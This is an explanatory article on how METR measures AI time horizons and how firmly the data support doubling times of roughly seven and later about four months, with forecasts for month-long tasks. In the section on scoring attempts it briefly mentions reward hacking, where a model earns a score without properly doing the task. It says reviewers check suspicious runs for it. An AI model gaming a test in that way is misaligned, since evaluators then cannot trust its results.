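# How Firm Is the Doubling Trend in AI Time Horizons? The Statistics of METR's Measurements, 2025–2026

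## How a time horizon and its doubling time are calculated

A time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR has continued to measure new models, and published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026.

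When METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates, they grow roughly exponentially. The first published figure for their doubling time, the time they take to double, was about seven months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, mention that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development. They caution that each point on METR's chart is a statistical estimate, unlike a transistor count, which is a physical quantity.

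METR uses time horizons because a typical benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty, as the METR researcher David Rein explains in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Early models score near zero, and a few years later every new model scores near the maximum. Researchers then compare old and new models only by roughly judging which benchmark was harder. METR wanted a single scale that could measure both GPT-2, from 2019, and the newest models.

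### The task suite

METR takes its tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) is its own collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench, also METR's, is a small set of machine-learning research problems that are each meant to take eight hours. SWAA (software atomic actions) contains the shortest tasks, which are single steps of a programmer's work that take seconds.

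| Source | Task length | Tasks, March 2025 suite | Tasks, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | 170 | 228 |

In one three-second task, the solver identifies which of four files is a shell script, and the file names reveal the answer. In a 56-minute task, the solver writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the solver writes custom code for a graphics processor, aiming to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

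Kwa and colleagues included the SWAA tasks so that they could measure older models. GPT-3 solved none of the HCAST tasks, so without easier ones they could not have estimated its time horizon.

Every task is self-contained, and a program can score it. Rein says METR emphasizes software mainly because its chief worry is AI that speeds up AI research and because software is much easier to grade than, say, fiction. The horizons therefore apply only to this kind of work. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, writes in a note for METR (2026) that the same method gave similar horizons for mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use.

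METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its estimates, gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. METR would count these as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel.

### Task length

METR measures how long a task takes by paying people, called baseliners, to do it. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and they get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI models. Each timed attempt is called a baseline. METR collected more than 800 baselines for the first suite, totaling 2,529 hours of work. METR staff did the SWAA tasks themselves. They used a purpose-built web app because the usual set-up adds several seconds of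 overhead, and some of these tasks take less than two seconds.

The task length is the geometric mean of the successful baselines, which is the nth root of the product of their n completion times. If one baseliner needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because completion times vary widely, and one slow baseliner can raise an ordinary average a lot. They estimate that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

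METR excludes failed baselines when it calculates a task's length. Kwa and colleagues argue that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a machine, such as lacking a particular skill, getting bored, or giving up early because the pay scheme made it worthwhile to move on to the next task. METR sets the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours. Where it has no usable baseline, a researcher or another expert estimates the length. This was the case for 21 tasks in the first suite and, by Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the tasks in the January 2026 suite. When it calculates time horizons, METR treats all these lengths as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) aims to relax this simplification.

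Baseliners start without prior context on a task, so they take longer than people who know the work. On a few real problems from METR's own code repository, Kwa and colleagues found that outside baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 81 minutes. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

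A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work. People often misread it as how long the AI model runs, but models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a human.

### From attempts to a time horizon

METR runs each model in a scaffold, a program that passes the instructions to the model, lets it run commands and returns the results until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task; METR's web page gives six as the usual number. METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at human level. For HCAST, this is the target the baseliners had to hit, and for RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model earns the score without doing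 the task properly.

The result is a success rate for each model on each task. The rates tend to fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the task length. Fitting the model gives h, the 50% horizon, and β, the slope parameter. When t equals h, the expression in the outer brackets is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

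The slope parameter is easier to grasp through odds. The formula is equivalent to saying that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. With β = 0.86, each doubling of task length divides the odds by about 1.8. A model with h = 120 minutes and that slope would have these predicted success rates:

| Task length | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
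| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete nearly a quarter of the eight-hour tasks and fail one in seven of the 15-minute tasks.

The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate p, which METR writes, in a 2026 refresher on its method, as

h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% horizon, 1/p − 1 is one quarter. With h = 120 minutes and β = 0.86, one quarter to the power 1/0.86 is almost exactly 0.2, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. This is a realistic ratio: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A steeper curve would narrow the gap. With β = 1.2 and the same h, the 80% horizon would be 38 minutes. (The logarithms here are natural ones. Nguyen and Fithian work in base 2, so their β for the same curve is smaller by a factor of 0.69.)

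This second formula has to be used with caution. It also gives a 99% horizon, about 34 seconds in the example, but Kwa thinks measuring one would take around 300 highly varied tasks in every band of lengths. Even the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because two numbers, h and β, describe the whole curve. If a new model starts to solve a few very long tasks and is otherwise unchanged from its predecessor, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks.

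Statisticians who analyse school examinations face a similar problem. They usually use item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long it takes humans. A model's horizon is therefore measured in minutes and does not depend on how other models performed. This method assumes that difficulty for an AI model rises in step with the logarithm of human time, which is roughly true on average. When Kwa and colleagues compared the models' average success rate with the logarithm of task length, length accounted for about 80% of the variation. But tasks of the same length still differ widely in how difficult they are for models.

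Because of those differences, a model with a two-hour horizon can reliably solve some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, though the horizon is often misread as a 50% chance on each. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models: 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt were a separate draw at the probability the curve assigns. An eighth attempt at a task therefore adds little information, much less than a new task would.

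### Weights and confidence intervals

METR finds h and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the pair that makes the observed results most probable. In symbols, it maximises the sum, over all tasks, of

w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

where S is the model's actual success rate on a task, p is the rate on the curve and w is a weight. METR does this for each model separately.

The weight reduces the influence of near-duplicate tasks. HCAST has a family of crossword tasks, for instance, with one task for a 3×3 puzzle and another for a 5×5. A model that can do one can probably do the other, so ten such tasks provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. METR gives each task in a family of n tasks the weight 1/√n. A family of 16 then counts as much as four unrelated tasks, a compromise between counting it as 16 tasks and counting it as one. The January 2026 suite has 79 families,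 with between 1 and 20 tasks in each.

METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap to estimate how much the horizon would vary with a different set of tasks. The bootstrap draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, then attempts within each task. It then fits the curve again and records the new horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Reproducing METR's analysis takes about 300,000 logistic fits by Kwa's count, mainly because of this procedure.

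METR redraws task families and tasks before redrawing attempts, to estimate how much the horizon would change with a new set of tasks of the same general kind. Redrawing only attempts would treat the suite as if it contained every software task, and the intervals would be far too narrow because the outcome seldom changes between attempts. With new tasks, the estimate could usually change a lot. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on the first suite, with an interval of 68 to 281 minutes, a factor of two in each direction. Kwa calls that typical of the models before the end of 2025.

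The bootstrap resamples only what is in the suite, so if METR's tasks are systematically easier to automate than ordinary software work, every resampled suite will be too. The interval also does not account for errors in the task lengths, or for the possibility that a logistic curve has the wrong shape.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The doubling time comes out of a second fit. METR takes the logarithm of each horizon, plots it against the date on which the developer announced the model, and draws the best straight line by ordinary least squares:

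log h = a + b × (release date)

A straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope b. If log h rises by 0.0033 a day, the doubling time is 0.693/0.0033, or 210 days, about seven months. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months and by a factor of eight if it doubles every four. Going from two hours to the 167 working hours of a month-long task takes between six and seven doublings, which is about three years and nine months at the slower pace and a little over two years at the faster one.

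Nguyen and Fithian stress that the first fit, the logistic curve, does not use release dates. The curve therefore does not push later models towards longer horizons, and the exponential pattern is a finding about the data. However, the pattern rests on few points. The trend line includes only models that were the best available when they were released, which were 17 of the 33 models METR had measured on the first suite and 11 of 14 on the January 2026 suite.

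The doubling time is thus estimated in two stages, each with its own error. The first uses a few hundred tasks to estimate each model's horizon, and the second fits a line to a dozen or so of these uncertain horizons to get a slope. Unlike the first, the second stage requires deciding in which year the line should start and whether it should be straight. Ordinary least squares also gives every model the same weight, however wide its interval, although Kwa and colleagues report that weighting the points differently barely changed the result. They concede that working in stages discards information and suggest that a single model of the whole process might use the data better.

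METR carries the first layer's uncertainty into the second. It can refit the line for each redrawn set of tasks, and the spread of the slopes gives a confidence interval for the doubling time. This bootstrap redraws task families, tasks and attempts but keeps the list of models fixed, so the interval does not reflect how much the slope depends on which models happened to be released. Kwa and colleagues examined that in a separate test by redrawing the models.

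The interval for the doubling time is much narrower than the intervals for single models' horizons. This is partly because the horizons on the chart range from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in any one of them is small compared with the total rise. It is also partly because the models are all tested on the same tasks and so share their errors. If the tasks happen to be easy for their length, every horizon comes out too long. If each is too long by a factor of two, every point on the logarithmic chart moves up by the same distance and the slope does not change. A forecast from the line would then be early by only one doubling time. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. This reasoning does not hold for an error that grows with task length. Such an error would inflate the horizons of the newest models, the only ones that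 solve many long tasks, but not GPT-2's, so the line would be too steep and the doubling time too short.

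## March 2025: a seven-month doubling time and the first forecast for month-long tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) drew the first trend line through about a dozen frontier models released since 2019 and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over those six years. (The paper's own counts of the models range from 11 to 13.) The data came from 170 tasks and more than 800 baselines. GPT-2 had the shortest horizon. It could not take in enough text at once to run in METR's scaffold, so the researchers gave it a zero on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, none of which the far stronger GPT-3 had solved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at about 50 minutes.

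Later in 2025 Kwa and colleagues added OpenAI's o3 to the data and presented a revised paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with the word "Software" inserted in the title. The two versions differ slightly in their figures:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 50 minutes | o3, about 110 minutes |
| Doubling time, 2019–2025 | about seven months | 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) |
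| Doubling time, 2023–2025, without SWAA | within 11% of the figure for all years | 172 days |
| Central forecast for month-long tasks | late 2029 | mid-2029 |
| The same, from 2024–2025 models only | half the probability in 2027 and early 2028 | half the probability in late 2026 and 2027 |

The revised interval runs from five and a half months to eight. The straight line fits the logarithms of the horizons closely, with an R² (the share of their variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.96. But because the chart spans about 12 doublings, single models can lie half a doubling or more off the line without lowering R² much.

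Kwa and colleagues also tried a linear and a hyperbolic curve, and both fitted poorly. They decided against curves with more parameters because, with 12 models, these would probably fit the noise. They point out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so the data could not show whether or when growth would level off. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis of the January 2026 suite, reports the same difficulty with newer models, as four curve shapes fit the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

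### Why the slope is firmer than any single horizon

All the models take the same tasks, so an error they share shifts the trend line without changing its slope. Three hypothetical models, released 14 months apart with true horizons of 4, 16 and 64 minutes, show how much this matters for a forecast. The measured horizon is twice the true one for every model in the first case, and for only the newest model in the second.

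| | True horizons | All doubled | Only the newest doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4 min | 8 min | 4 min |
| Second model, 14 months later | 16 min | 32 min | 16 min |
| Third model, 28 months later | 64 min | 128 min | 128 min |
| Fitted doubling time | 7 months | 7 months | 5.6 months |
| Wait from the third release to a 167-hour horizon | 51 months | 44 months | 36 months |

A twofold error in every model's horizon brings the forecast forward by seven months. The same error in only the newest model's horizon makes the trend line steeper, which brings the forecast forward by 15 months.

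Kwa and colleagues make the same comparison with real numbers. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, slightly slower than their main estimate, those doublings would take 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time would add 4.8. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's announcement accompanying the paper, says that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast would move by only about two years.

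The models share only part of their error. Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success on a task departed from what the task's length predicted, and compared these departures between pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.38, so a task that is unexpectedly easy for one model tends to be easy for the others too. This supports the argument, but the correlation is well short of 1, and the error the models don't share can still change the slope of the trend line.

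### Checks on the method

Other analysts might have made different choices in the fit. Kwa and colleagues tried ten combinations of two such choices, varying whether tasks from large families got less weight and changing the strength of the regularization (a small penalty on extreme slopes in the logistic fit) from 0.01 to 0.2. In other checks, they dropped the RE-Bench tasks, used the fastest or slowest baseline for each task instead of the average, and replaced release dates with estimated training dates. They describe the results as largely robust to these changes, although they ran many of the checks on a slightly earlier version of the analysis. The 80% horizons doubled at a similar pace to the 50% ones, but both come from the same fitted curves, so their agreement adds less support than two independent measurements would.

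Using graded scores instead of pass or fail made more difference, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to nearly two hours and making the trend steeper. The researchers give two reasons to discount this result. Averaging half marks on a task is usually easier than matching a human half the time, and longer tasks are more likely to have graded scores, so graded scoring favours the newest models.

#### Leaving out the shortest tasks

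The SWAA tasks determine the early end of the trend line but have little effect on the recent end. GPT-2 solved 40% of them, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%. From GPT-4 on, every model that Kwa and colleagues list with a SWAA score solved at least 97%.

The SWAA tasks were also a late addition. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues had measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench alone, and found a doubling time of about six months. Only two of the nine dated from 2023, and the error bars were very wide. With only the 2024 models, the estimate fell to about three months. An extrapolation from such a short period would have depended heavily on the starting date, so METR developed the SWAA tasks to extend the trend back to 2019, and finished them all before seeing any model's attempts.

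With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 added, the fit without SWAA gives a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 for the whole period. METR considers the difference to be within the margin of error, and 172 is inside the interval of 166 to 240 days, though near its lower end. The check shows that the short tasks did not create the exponential growth, but it is too imprecise to show that the pace was constant. The shorter doubling time could equally be an early sign of a speed-up.

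Another worry is that GPT-2's horizon is not known precisely. In a note published by METR in January 2026, Kwa argues that it hardly matters whether the figure is half a second or three seconds, because the slope is "pretty similar". A crude calculation supports this. A line drawn through GPT-2 and o3 alone has a doubling time of 165 days if GPT-2's horizon was half a second and 203 days if it was three seconds. The real fit changes less because the other models also constrain it.

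#### SWE-bench Verified

The largest disagreement with the main estimate came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem if its fix passes the project's tests. Contractors had sorted the problems by how long they thought an engineer would need: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of each range as the task length, applied the same method to six models, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, a third of their main estimate.

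| Model | Release | Horizon, METR's tasks | Horizon, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | June 2024 | 18.2 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 29.0 min | 16.9 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min |

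The two benchmarks roughly agree about o1 but differ by a factor of seven or eight about the two oldest models. METR suspects that the time estimates are at least partly responsible. The contractors were asked to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas METR's baseliners start with no knowledge of it. Getting to know the code is most of the work on a five-minute fix but a small part of a four-hour one, so the estimates make the easy problems look much too short. The weaker models solve mainly easy problems, so they get horizons that are much too low, which makes the trend line too steep.

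To test this explanation, Kwa and colleagues had baseliners attempt six of the problems. Four came from the under-15-minute category, where the analysis had assumed 3.9 minutes per problem. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9. The two problems from the one-to-four-hour category took an average of 132 minutes, compared with the assumed 120. The estimate for the shortest category was therefore too low by a factor of about eight, while the estimate for the longer one was nearly right. Multiplying the horizons of GPT-4 1106 and Claude 3 Opus by that factor gives about 10 and 7 minutes, close to their results on METR's tasks. The explanation fits well, but the correction is based on only four problems.

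The models' release dates explain another part of the gap. All six came out within 13 months, while the 207-day doubling time comes from a trend covering six years, so comparing the two exaggerates the disagreement. A straight line through the same six models' horizons on METR's own tasks gives a doubling time of about 155 days, compared with 70 on SWE-bench Verified. The case is still a reason for caution about the correlated-errors argument. All the models took the same tasks, yet the slope was wrong by a factor of about two, because the errors in task length were much larger for short tasks than for long ones.

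### The forecast for month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to tasks that take a month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts given a month for any task would surpass people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees start to be useful after about a month, so a model with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge that METR's tasks leave out. The forecast is narrower than Ngo's idea because it covers software tasks at a 50% success rate.

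The revised paper's central estimate is mid-2029. Counting 207-day doublings from o3's 110 minutes gives a slightly earlier date, the end of 2028, because o3 lay almost a full doubling above the fitted line, where the forecast starts.

To see how far the date might move, the researchers altered the data at random 10,000 times for each of several sources of error and recorded the forecast each time. Their sensitivity analysis has these rows:

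| Row | What changes each time | Source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | which tasks are in the suite | few tasks, of uneven difficulty for their length |
| Runs | which attempts count | luck from one attempt to the next |
| Models | which models the line passes through | few models |
| Weighting and regularization | the two settings described above | choices by the analysts |
| Baseline noise | each task's length, multiplied by its own random factor | variation in human working times |
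| All of these, 2019–2025 | everything above | overall error in the past trend |
| All of these, 2024–2025 only | everything above, with only recent models | the same, if the recent pace continues |

Most of the uncertainty comes from tasks and runs together. The tasks probably account for most of that share, because repeated attempts at a task seldom change the outcome.

Baseline noise had little effect, as Kwa confirms in the note for METR. This is expected because the test gives each task its own random factor, so overestimates of some lengths cancel underestimates of others. The test cannot detect an error in the same direction across a whole class of tasks, such as the one in SWE-bench Verified.

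The largest change in the date, shown in the last row, comes from fitting only the models from 2024 and 2025. This brings the forecast forward by about two and a half years, according to METR, with half of the probability in 2027 and the months around it. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in this version because it used six models in the first paper and seven in the revision.

For the full period, the first version gave an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The revised version starts the interval in mid-2028 but gives two different end dates, mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another. The earlier end date fits better with the revised version's statement that the interval is about two years wide.

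#### What the interval leaves out

An interval of two years is narrow for a forecast four years ahead, and Kwa and colleagues warn that it omits most of their uncertainty. It accounts for errors in measuring the past trend, but not for the chance that the trend will change or that results on METR's tasks will fail to carry over to real work.

The researchers discussed three reasons why the pace might change. Developers had begun training models to act as agents that carry out many steps towards a goal, which could speed up growth for years or give a single boost that soon runs out. The computing power used to train leading models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and it was unclear whether the world could supply several more such increases. AI might also take over part of AI research, and the researchers thought this likely once horizons reached tens of hours. They expected agent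 training and AI's contribution to research to shorten the doubling time, and limits on computing power to lengthen it somewhat, but they did not try to quantify any of these effects.

METR lists several ways in which its tasks are tidier than real work. A program scores them, no other people or AI agents are involved, nothing changes unless the model changes it, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. To measure the effect of messiness, METR checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features of messy work and gave each task a point for every feature it had. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

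Models did worse on messier tasks, with each extra point of messiness associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. But between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the tidier and the messier group. If that pattern held for real work, messiness would delay the forecast date without changing the slope of the trend, like the constant factor in the invented example. However, none of the tasks scored above 8 for messiness, and most month-long projects are probably messier than that.

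METR's announcement contains a looser estimate that allows for more of these doubts. The researchers were "fairly confident" of a rate between one and four doublings a year, while the statistical interval of 166 to 240 days corresponds to only 1.5 to 2.2 doublings a year. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute time horizon in February 2025, AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2027 at four doublings a year, or in late 2032 at one. This range of nearly six years is a better guide to what METR believed in March 2025 than the two-year interval.

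#### What Kwa still stands by

In January 2026, Kwa wrote in a note for METR that many readers overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support. By then, horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, compared with the factor of 2.4 that a seven-month doubling time would have produced. Kwa still stood by the two numbers he considered most important: a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, and a straight extrapolation to month-long tasks in 2030. He considered the exact horizon of any one model much less important.

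Kwa defends the slope by citing the range of task lengths, which covers a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated its longest tasks by a factor of two relative to its shortest, the true range would be about 12 doublings, and a trend across all of it would have a doubling time only 8% longer. The same error would distort a one-year trend far more, because the horizon doubles only a few times in a year. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

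Kwa is also cautious about what the forecast horizons would mean in practice. METR's tasks are all self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a human, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. The measurements therefore cannot show whether a model with a horizon of several years could do a person's job entirely alone or would need as much feedback from a manager as a person does.

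He adds that METR did the minimum work needed for a sufficiently robust result, because writing tasks and paying baseliners were so expensive. The 170 tasks were enough to estimate the long-run slope but not for some of the finer analyses, and the suite was running short of tasks longer than two hours.

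## 2025: an apparent speed-up from seven months to about four

METR's original time-horizon paper already contained signs that growth had sped up. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019–2025 but 143 days for the 2024 models alone, and the newest model in the revised version, OpenAI's o3, was well above the long-run trend line. They drew no firm conclusion because only seven frontier models dated from 2024 and 2025, which left it "unclear if this is noise". They recommended formally testing for a change of slope if the faster growth continued.

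In July 2025, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at about four months. In January 2026, after adding models from the rest of 2025, METR calculated 109 days on the same task suite. Neither figure alone shows that the underlying rate had changed, because a steady trend with some scatter also has fast and slow periods.

### The o3 test

Kwa and colleagues report a p-value of 0.006 for o3's distance above the line. This means that if the old trend had continued, with models scattered randomly around a single straight line, a model would land at least as far out as o3 about six times in a thousand. The result held when the researchers switched to graded scores, and they took it as a hint that the trend in 2024 and early 2025 was faster.

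The test is good evidence that o3 was unusual for its date, but weak evidence about the rate of growth. A single high point could reflect faster growth, a one-time jump followed by growth at the old rate, or a set of tasks that happened to suit o3. The paper's data end with o3, which is too early to distinguish these explanations.

The p-value of 0.006 is also exact only if the researchers would have tested o3 whatever the data looked like. An outlier among any of the 12 models on the trend line might have attracted attention. With 12 independent chances of 0.6% each, the probability of at least one such outlier is about 7%. The original 0.6% is therefore too low, though 7% is probably too high because the newest model is the natural one to test.

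Finally, o3's horizon is uncertain. METR's January 2026 list puts it at 94 minutes on the first suite, with an interval of 48 to 165 minutes, compared with about 110 in the paper. Using the lower figure reduces o3's excess over the trend, which was a little under one doubling, by roughly a quarter of a doubling.

### The models that followed

The table below compares the horizons measured for later 2025 models on the first suite with those that steady growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have produced. That model was released on 24 February 2025 and has a horizon of 56 minutes in METR's list.

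| Model | Release in 2025 | Measured horizon (95% interval) | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April | 94 min (48–165) | 66 min | 75 min |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 109 min (48–235) | 88 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 138 min (68–281) | 97 min | 142 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 173 min (81–411) | 137 min | 257 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 289 min (110–1,268) | 140 min | 264 min |

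All five models did better than the slower trend predicts, and three of them fell short of the faster one. Yet every interval contains both predictions, so no single model could settle the matter. (The intervals make the ambiguity look somewhat worse than it is, because part of each model's error is shared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.)

A single model can change the estimated doubling time considerably, as the last two rows show. The horizon doubled every 165 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but every 115 days if the period ends with Claude Opus 4.5, released five days later.

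In August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. By these estimates, progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. Greenblatt had thought progress could plausibly be much faster, with a horizon of up to eight hours by that summer, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success.

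Greenblatt also warned that a one-time bump at o3 could explain the faster pace, with growth since then closer to the historical average. METR's figures support this, with the horizon doubling at a rate of once every 204 days from o3 to GPT-5. However, that rate is based on two models less than four months apart, whose horizons differ by about half a doubling.

The estimates also depend on how models are dated. Greenblatt counted o3 in 2025, when OpenAI released it, although OpenAI had announced it in December 2024. Using the earlier date would shift some of the growth from 2025 into 2024. Estimates of the 2024 doubling time already varied widely, from 185 days in Greenblatt's analysis to 143 days in METR's paper and about three months in METR's exploratory work without the shortest tasks.

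Greenblatt expected a doubling time of around 170 days over the next two years. That rate implies a horizon of about 215 minutes in late November 2025, counting from GPT-5. The two November models had horizons of 173 and 289 minutes.

### The same pace on other benchmarks

If the faster growth came from some peculiarity of METR's tasks, other benchmarks should not show it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some basis for estimating how long the problems would take people.

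Where a benchmark published scores for individual problems or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR fitted the horizon and the slope parameter as usual. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which is not enough to fit both. For these, METR assumed a slope parameter of 0.6, about the average on its own suite, and looked for the horizon that would produce the reported score. For multiple-choice questions, it also allowed for lucky guesses.

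| Domain | Benchmarks | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use through a graphical interface or web browser | OSWorld, WebArena | similar, from much shorter horizons |
| Self-driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving software | about 20 months |

Time horizons on METR's own suite doubled about every four months, which was in the middle of the software and reasoning group. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain. The recent pace is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks.

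It is weaker evidence that the pace had changed, because several of these benchmarks lack results from the slower period. The earliest model on the LiveCodeBench leaderboard, for example, is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Results from only 2024 and 2025 can confirm a four-month doubling time in those years, but can't show whether progress was slower before.

The estimates may also overstate how fast horizons are growing. METR tested its rough method, which uses only overall scores, on mathematics, science and programming problems for which it also had detailed results. In all three cases, the rough method showed faster growth than the detailed results. This was partly because data were missing for models from early 2024, and partly because the assumed slope parameter was wrong. The true value on LiveCodeBench is much higher, so the method turned modest gains in score into large gains in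 horizon. METR adds that researchers may tend to publish benchmarks in areas where progress is about to be quick, and that benchmark problems nearly always take little effort to score, which makes them easy to train on. It regards each benchmark's result as noisy and puts more trust in the overall pattern.

### How precisely a few models fix a doubling time

The uncertainty in a fitted slope b has a standard formula:

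SE(b) = s / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the slope. Here s is the typical distance of a model from the line, xᵢ is each model's release date, and x̄ is the average date. The standard error shrinks when models lie closer to the line, when there are more of them, and above all when their dates are more spread out. For evenly spaced models, doubling the length of the period halves the error, while doubling the number of models within the same period reduces it by only about 30%.

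Suppose, for illustration, that models scatter around the true trend line by half a doubling, a factor of 1.4 in either direction, and that their release dates are evenly spaced. One analyst fits a trend to seven models released over 14 months and gets a doubling time of four months. Another fits 12 models released over six years and gets seven months.

| | 7 models over 14 months | 12 models over 6 years |
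|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope, doublings per month | 0.250 | 0.143 |
| Spread of dates, √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²) | 12.3 months | 78.3 months |
| Standard error of the slope | 0.041 | 0.0064 |
| Doubling time, slope ± 1.96 standard errors | 3.0 to 5.9 months | 6.4 to 7.7 months |
| The same, with s estimated from the data | 2.8 to 6.9 months | 6.4 to 7.8 months |

Relative to its size, the slope from the short period is almost four times as uncertain. The last row is wider because the multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the analyst already knows how much models scatter around the line. In practice, the scatter has to be estimated from the same few points. Seven points leave only five independent pieces of information after the line's slope and intercept are estimated, so the multiplier rises to 2.57 and the range for the short period extends almost to seven months.

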